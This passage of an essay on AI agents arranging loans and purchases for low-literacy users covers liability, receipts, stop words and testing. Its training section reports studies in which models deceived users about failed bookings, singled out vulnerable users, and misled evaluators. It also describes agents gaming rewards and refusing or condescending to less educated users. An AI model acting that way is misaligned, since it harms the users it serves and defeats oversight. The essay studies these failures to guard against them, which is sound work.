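The payment schemes do not settle who pays when a purchase is disputed. AP2 provides evidence for disputes but no rule for resolving them, and Verifiable Intent excludes dispute resolution. OpenAI's ChatGPT Wallet, launched in November 2026, asks the user to approve every purchase. Under its terms, sellers are responsible for delivery and returns, and existing card protections still apply. Wagman says these protections do not clearly cover an agent's bad judgement, and doubts that the industry will agree on a rule by itself, because each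 company would rather the others paid.

Wagman suggests assigning each loss to whoever could have prevented it most cheaply. Card companies did something similar when they introduced chips. They made businesses that had not adopted the technology responsible for certain losses from counterfeit cards, which gave those businesses a strong reason to upgrade. When an agent ignores its instructions, the developer is usually the one who could have prevented the loss most cheaply. The experiments with liability for experts also suggest that the threat of having to pay improves behaviour.

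The main objection is that some users would lie. A customer who regrets a purchase could say she never asked for it, and the developer would have to pay or prove that she did. Developers might then charge more or turn away users they consider likely to complain. A good record of the conversation would expose many false claims, which gives honest developers a reason to keep one.

### A record the trader can use

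An email with a signed contract attached is no use to the trader. She needs a record that she can hear. Right after signing, the agent could give her a spoken receipt:

> I signed the loan just now. You have 200 dollars, and you owe 220 by the fourth market day from today. If you pay later, you could owe up to 280. To hear this again, say "receipt". If something is wrong, say your stop word.

The agent should read the figures from the lender's confirmation, not from its own plan, so that a mistake in the signing may show up. The user should also get a receipt when the agent tries something and fails. In Luitel's example, the agent reports that it searched three shops and tried to pay, but the purchase was blocked because the user had not authorized it.

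She should also be able to replay the original explanation, including the questions and her answers. If she asks in two months what she agreed to, a new summary from the model might differ from what it told her at the time. A five-minute call takes roughly 600 kilobytes at ordinary speech quality, so even a cheap phone can store it. The agent should keep a second copy of the recording, along with the English contract, where she can reach both from another phone.

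A single stop word should interrupt whatever the agent is doing. The trader should choose the word herself, since she may often say an ordinary word like "stop" to her customers. The agent should pause before asking any questions, because a mistaken pause usually delays her by only a few seconds, while failing to pause could cost her 80 dollars. The agent should resume only after she gives a clear yes.

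What the word can achieve depends on when she says it.

| When she says it | What the agent does | What she may still owe |
|---|---|---|
| Before the agent signs | Drops the loan | Nothing |
| After signing, before the money arrives | Asks the lender to cancel | Whatever the contract allows the lender to charge |
| After the money arrives, before she spends it | Asks to send the 200 dollars back | Possibly the first 20-dollar fee |
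| After she has bought her stock | Helps her plan to repay before the first renewal | 220 dollars or more |

The agent must tell her which of these applies. "I've stopped" would be a dangerous answer if the loan were still running.

When a user withdraws her permission, everyone who relies on it should be told. The agent should cancel its open mandates and tell the bank that the agent may no longer make transfers. Telling only the agent is not enough, because under Regulation E an American customer can remain liable for an agent's transfers until the bank hears from her. She should get a spoken confirmation that includes the time, in case the bank later denies being told.

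Whenever possible, the agent should also give her time to undo the action without penalty. The simplest way is to hold her signature for an hour after her final yes, while the offer is still open, and tell her that the stop word will cancel everything during that hour. Unlike a legal cooling-off period, this needs no cooperation from the lender. A message to a supplier might need only a minute's delay, which is long enough to catch a wrong name. For payments to strangers, it would be better for the bank to impose the delay, because a hijacked agent could skip its own waiting period.

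### Privacy, and whom the recording serves

A recording of the trader's call contains her voice, details of her debts and perhaps her customers' voices. If she shares her phone with her family, anyone who says "receipt" might learn that she has borrowed money. Playing it back should therefore require a code or fingerprint, and the agent should ask whether she can talk privately before it plays anything aloud. She should be able to refuse to have the audio kept and still get a written record that someone else can read to her.

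The other companies need much less than the full recording. AP2 shares only the limits that each company must check, and puts the price ceiling in the payment mandate, which goes to the payment companies. A seller that knew a customer would pay up to 200 dollars could charge her 199 next time. The trader's lender needs proof that she agreed to the loan's terms, but it doesn't need to hear her discuss last month's sales. Her developer could give the lender a hash of the full recording, which would let a court confirm later that nobody had edited the recording.

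The greater danger is that the developer keeps the recording mainly to defend itself. In a dispute, it could play the five seconds in which she says "borrow" and leave out the two wrong answers she gave first. Companies already use signatures this way, as one would expect from Beauchamp and Faden's distinction between real authorization and institutional approval. A longer recording could even hurt her, since a judge who hears her give the right answer may not ask whether the agent had hidden a cheaper offer.

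Several rules would make the record more useful to her. She should automatically receive the same complete copy as the developer. The record should include the other offers the agent found, any commission, and the failed attempts at explanation. If the developer loses the recording or produces only part of it, a court should assume that whatever is missing would have supported her. The European rule about payment records should also apply here, so that a recorded yes counts as evidence of her permission but not as conclusive proof.

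The developer should keep the audio only as long as someone could reasonably need it. The trader's loan can run for 120 days, and she may discover a problem only when she makes the last payment, so deleting the recording after a month would mostly protect the developer. Once she has repaid the loan and the time for complaints has passed, the developer should delete its copy and let her decide what to do with hers.

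## Training and testing an agent to ask properly

Recordings of the trader's calls could also serve as training data. They show which requests ended in a yes, and a developer that earns a commission on signed loans may want an agent that gets more loans signed.

### What a reward for approval teaches

In reinforcement learning, a model tries many responses, and training makes the kinds that score high more likely. If the agent scores 1 for a yes and 0 for a no, it can raise its average by finding better loans, but also by hurrying over the renewals or calling when the trader is too busy to ask questions. A yes scores the same either way, and rewording a sentence is usually easier than finding a cheaper lender.

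In this invented example, 100 traders hear about the same 200-dollar loan. Seventy would repay on time and gain 40 dollars, and the other 30 would repay late and lose 20.

| | Short request | Full explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Say yes | 90 | 70 |
| Say yes and would gain | 63 | 63 |
| Say yes and would lose | 27 | 7 |
| Combined gain for the traders | 1,980 dollars | 2,380 dollars |
| Say yes and pass a comprehension check | 30 | 60 |
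| Pass the check, whatever they decide | 33 | 85 |

Rewarding an agent for approvals favours the short request, which gets 20 more approvals than the full explanation. All 20 come from traders who lose money by borrowing, so the group ends up 400 dollars worse off. The full explanation does better in the last three rows, each of which could be the basis for a different reward.

### Two experiments from 2024

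In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained chatbots on simulated users' ratings. In one task, the user wanted to book something, such as a flight, but the booking tool failed. The user could not see the failure and tended to give a bad rating if the chatbot mentioned it. The chatbot, a version of Meta's Llama 3, learned to say that the booking had gone through or to talk the user out of booking.

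In another task, users described their problems as they would to a therapist. In one version, only 2% of them rewarded the chatbot for encouraging harmful behaviour such as drug use. The chatbot learned to recognize these users from how they described themselves and encouraged them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Its scores on standard tests for flattery and toxic language stayed the same.

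The researchers then had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking task, the chatbot stopped lying but still learned to talk users out of booking, which is harder to detect. In the therapy task, they mixed in ordinary safety training data, which did little even when it made up three-quarters of the total.

The researchers used small chatbots, simulated all the users with language models, and chose tasks in which they expected trouble. The results are therefore weak evidence of how often commercial agents behave this way. But the chatbots learned from the ratings alone to single out vulnerable users. The trader is in much the same position as the user with the failed booking, because she cannot see what the agent does on the lender's website.

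*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) found a similar effect with real people. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge a model's answer to a question about a long text, and ten students had ten minutes to judge whether a program worked. Both groups earned more for correct judgements. The researchers compared each model before and after training on a reward that imitated human approval.

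| Task and source of the reward | Change in approval | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, from ratings of similar answers | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, from general chatbot ratings | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, from two simple tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training made the models' answers barely more correct. On the reading task, the models became better at inventing evidence and defending wrong answers consistently. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness itself, the model misled people far less often when it was wrong.

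These evaluators were skilled and had the text or program in front of them. The study did not include less skilled evaluators, so it cannot show how much worse someone like the trader would do.

All the models in both experiments are old and small. The behavior of newer models still depends heavily on their objective, as GPT-5.1's did in Erlei and Meub's market game, although they changed the model's instructions, not its training.

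### Rewarding something other than a yes

The developer could wait until it knows how the loan turned out, then reward the agent for what the trader gained compared with the other offers she could have taken. This reward comes closest to what she wants, but it can take 120 days, and bad luck such as rain on market day affects it. An agent could also game the reward in several ways.

If the score comes from the trader's own rating, the agent can tell her that the loan went well, and she may have no way to check. The developer should base the score on repayment records and the prices of other loans instead. If the score counts only losses on loans the agent arranged, the agent can avoid every loss by arranging no loans, so the score must also count the gains that traders missed. If it counts only on-time repayment, the agent may press her to sell her stock cheaply on day 29.

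A second option is to give the agent credit for an approval only if the user passes a comprehension check. The agent could then learn to leak the answers, choose easy questions or drill the user on the exact sentence the marker expects. Wen's programming models did something similar. After training on two simple tests per problem, they wrote faulty programs that also passed the evaluators' own tests. It helps to use a separate marker and questions the agent has not seen.

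A worse flaw is that this reward still rewards the agent only for a yes. In the table, 25 traders understand the full explanation and decline. The agent scores nothing for them, so it has a reason to keep trying to change their minds. If it pressures ten of them into agreeing, its score rises from 60 to 70, and all ten can still pass the check.

The third possibility removes that incentive by giving an informed no the same score as an informed yes. The full explanation then scores 85 and the short one 33, and the agent gains nothing by pressuring anyone who has decided. But it also gains nothing by finding a better loan, since it can explain a bad one just as clearly. The developer also needs to score the quality of the offer, which it can do before the user answers.

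Developers can also reintroduce a reward for approval by accident. They often train agents to finish tasks, and if a loan the user declines counts as an unfinished task, the agent again gets a higher reward when the user says yes. A task that ends in an informed refusal should count as finished.

It is probably best to train the agent on the quality of its offer and on how well the user understands it, whatever they decide, and to keep the delayed outcomes for checking the results. Once a developer trains on a measure, a high score may mean that the agent serves users better or that it has learned to game the measure. To tell which, the developer needs at least one measure that the agent has never trained on.

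### What developers tell their models

Developers also write documents describing how their models should behave, and use them in training. In the October 2025 edition of its Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) tells its models to consider which actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and to ask clarifying questions where appropriate. OpenAI has since published another edition, dated August 2026. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* adds that agents should fill in missing details themselves while carefully controlling their effects on the real world. It also says OpenAI intends to optimize responses for the user's benefit rather than for revenue, which would rule out training an agent to sell loans for commission.

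*Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith) describes how Anthropic wants its model, Claude, to behave. Claude should respect users' right to make decisions about their own lives, so it may voice a concern but should then generally do as they ask. It should consider their long-term wellbeing without being paternalistic. It should ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous, and should basically never deceive anyone.

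One list of faults to avoid includes needless warnings, condescension about people's ability to make informed decisions, and unnecessary check-ins on simple tasks. Another rules out actions by Claude that could cause severe or irreversible harm, even if a user asks for them. Neither covers a user who agrees to something she has misunderstood.

That case is difficult because the two lists conflict. A model too focused on avoiding condescension might skip the question about day 70, while one too focused on avoiding irreversible harm might refuse an ordinary loan. The constitution also lets Claude decline without giving its reasons, as long as it says that it is not helping. This may be sensible when someone asks about weapons, but it would leave the trader with no reasons to dispute.

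Microsoft published a draft of Microsoft AI's 37-page *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* in September 2026. It intends the code to guide the development of its models from 2027, according to *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026). *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that the draft bans certain actions and that Microsoft has asked the public for comments. The draft ranks human control above finishing a task and requires a model to fail a task rather than work around the rules, according to *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (THE Journal, 2026).

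Such a rule should stop an agent from looking for a way around a denied prompt. But being able to stop an agent helps a user only if she knows when to do it. The trader could still end up owing 280 dollars despite having a stop word, because nothing she heard gave her a reason to say it.

The clarifying questions that OpenAI and Anthropic describe help the agent find out what the user wants. The trader's agent already knows that she wants 200 dollars, but it doesn't know whether she understands the loan it found. Asking about that needs a separate rule, such as: "Before an action that could cost the user a lot and that she can't easily undo, ask her to say what it will commit her to. If she can't, don't treat her yes as permission."

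An agent may not follow even a good rule. Anthropic warns that Claude may not always live up to the constitution, so a developer also has to test the agent.

### Worse answers for some users

An agent may also treat users unequally even when it isn't rewarded for doing so. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) gave three models multiple-choice questions, each preceded by a short description of the person asking. The table shows the share of science questions that two of the models answered correctly when the descriptions differed mainly in education and country.

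| Person asking | Claude 3 Opus | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| No description | 95.6% | 96.2% |
| More educated American | 94.1% | 95.4% |
| More educated Iranian | 94.8% | 96.0% |
| Less educated American | 91.7% | 96.2% |
| Less educated Iranian | 69.3% | 95.4% |

With another set of descriptions, GPT-4 also did 2 to 3 points worse on science for less educated people. The third model, Llama 3, did worse on science with every description in the table, including those of educated people.

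Claude 3 Opus also refused to answer 10.9% of the questions from less educated foreigners with limited English, compared with 3.6% when it had no description of the user. It refused less educated Americans 3.0% of the time and educated foreigners 3.8%, so the extra refusals came from the combination of traits. About 44% of its refusals to less educated users were condescending or mocking. It told one user that the terminology seemed beyond his experience of life in a small village.

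The model gave other people the correct answers, although some of these refusals may look considerate because it said it did not want to mislead anyone. An agent with the same habit might decide that the renewal clause is too complicated for the trader and leave it out.

Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that training on human ratings may contribute, because evaluators who know little about a subject tend to prefer answers that confirm their existing beliefs. They did not test this explanation. They used only English, and a language model wrote most of the descriptions. Some of these were caricatures, which may have exaggerated the effect. The models they tested are long out of date, and current ones may not have the same gaps.

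A developer can run a similar test on its own agent cheaply. The developer gives the agent the same loan contract 1,000 times for an accountant and 1,000 times for a market trader, changing only how the user describes herself and speaks, and counts how often the explanation includes the renewals, the 280 dollars and the right to refuse. If the accountant hears all three 98% of the time and the trader 90%, the developer has found a fault before involving any users. The test measures only what the agent tells people, so it cannot show whether they understand the explanation.

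### Five measures

A test with people should measure at least five things.

| Measure | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
| Unsafe approval rate | Of the actions participants should have denied, the share they approved |
| Wrongly denied actions | Of the actions they wanted, the share that did not go ahead |
| Comprehension | Of the people who said yes, the share who can say what they agreed to |
| Later regret | Of the people who said yes, the share who would now say no |
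| Gap between groups | The difference in each of these between, for example, strong and weak readers |

Any of these can mislead on its own. The next table uses invented results. The first agent asks briefly, the second explains and checks, and the third refuses nearly everything.

| | Brief agent | Careful agent | Refusing agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe approval rate | 45% | 20% | 3% |
| Wrongly denied actions | 5% | 9% | 60% |
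| Comprehension | 55% | 82% | 95% |
| Later regret | 25% | 9% | 4% |
| Gap in comprehension | 25 points | 8 points | 3 points |

The refusing agent has the best result on four of the five measures, but it would be useless to the trader.

To calculate the first two measures, the testers must know which actions each participant wants. They can ask beforehand, as Yan did, and then add a few actions that contradict the answers. Such actions should be rare, because people will be more suspicious than in ordinary life if half of the prompts ask them to approve something they don't want. People will also be more careful if they have something to lose, so the testers could give each participant 20 dollars to spend through the agent, let them keep what is left, and refund any losses afterwards.

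If testers measure comprehension only among people who agreed, an agent that discourages confused users from agreeing will score well even if it explains nothing. Testers should therefore also report what share of everyone asked both agreed and understood, and check what those who refused understood. An agent has also served a user badly if she turns down a good loan because she wrongly thinks the fee is 20 dollars a day.

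Regret takes the longest to measure, and people may regret a sound decision because business was slow. Asking "Did anything happen that you had not expected from what the agent told you?" is better than asking "Are you sorry?" The testers also have to find everyone again. Suppose 100 people borrowed, the testers reach 70, and 7 of those would now refuse the loan. That is 10% of the people reached, but the figure for all 100 could be anywhere from 7% to 37%, depending on the answers of the 30 they missed. People in trouble with a lender may be the least likely to answer the phone.

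### How many people to test

Small tests miss large differences. To compare comprehension in two groups, the number of people needed in each is roughly

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares who understand. The 1.96 limits the chance of reporting a gap that does not exist to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one. If 80% of strong readers and 70% of weak readers understand the loan, this gives

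*n* = 7.84 × (0.16 + 0.21) ÷ 0.01 ≈ 290.

The test therefore needs about 290 people per group, or 580 in total. The number needed per group falls to about 80 for a gap of 20 points (80% against 60%) and rises to about 1,090 for a gap of 5 points (80% against 75%).

The test usually needs more than 290 people in each group. If the developer wants to compare only people who said yes, and 60% do, it has to make the offer to about 483 people in each group to get 290. It also needs more people if it recruits from only a few markets, because traders in the same market use the same lenders and hear the same stories. If 5% of the variation in understanding lies between markets and each market supplies 20 people, the developer needs about 570 people in each group instead of 290.

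Showing that a new version of the agent narrows the gap is even harder. Suppose the old version gets 80% of strong readers and 60% of weak readers to understand, and the new one gets 85% and 75%. The gap falls from 20 points to 10. Detecting that change takes about 560 people in each of four groups, or 2,240 in total.

Finding no significant gap between two groups does not show that they are treated equally. With 290 people per group, and results of 78% for weak readers and 80% for the others, the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about 5 points in favour of the weak readers to 9 points against them. A developer that wants to claim equal treatment should decide in advance how large a gap it would accept, then test enough people to rule out a larger one.

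Averages can also hide the people most at risk. Suppose 90% of users read well. If 85% of them understand and only 40% of the other users do, overall comprehension is still 80.5%. The manipulated users in Williams and colleagues' experiment were even easier to miss, at 2% of the total. A random sample of 300 users would include about six of them. The developer has to recruit vulnerable users deliberately and set a pass mark that each group must meet.

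### Why simulated users are not enough

Testing an agent with thousands of people is expensive, so developers often have a language model play the user. This is useful for early work because a simulated user can try the stop word at every point in the conversation, or reveal that the agent fails when someone changes her mind twice.

However, a model that plays the trader cannot show how well people with low literacy understand, because it was trained on millions of contracts and can interpret terms such as automatic renewal. The developer can tell it to make mistakes, but it will then make the ones the developer expects. The trader's mistake about paying late was a guess based on how her suppliers might treat her, and someone who had never traded on credit might not think of it.

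A model playing the user also has no customers to serve, is not embarrassed to ask for a repeat, and receives every word unless someone simulates a bad phone line. Poole-Dayan and colleagues point out that models tend to exaggerate when developers ask them to imitate particular kinds of people. A simulated trader may therefore seem much more confused than a real one, or confused about the wrong things. Even Williams and colleagues had to switch to a stronger model for one of their tasks because the first did not play its users realistically enough.

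A developer could correct a simulation by checking it against real people, but would first need good data on how people with low literacy respond to the agent, the same data the developer had hoped to avoid collecting. The correction might also stop working when the agent changed, since a new explanation could confuse people in a new way.

The approval experiments described earlier are of limited help here, because their participants could presumably read the prompts. Medical researchers have shown that it is practical to test people with limited literacy. An agent test could follow Sudore's consent study, with the agent explaining and an independent interviewer asking the questions.

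The interviewer should speak the participant's language well and gain nothing from a good result. Two translators should translate the questions separately and compare their versions, since a clumsy translation could make a participant seem to understand less than she does. A short reading test should identify weak readers, because schooling is an unreliable guide to reading ability. Testers should give the reading test in private and after the main task, so that nobody starts the conversation feeling she has already failed.

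Participants have to consent to the test before it begins. Many of them cannot read the consent form, so the testers also need to use teach-back and an impartial witness. They should not enrol anyone who still does not understand the study.
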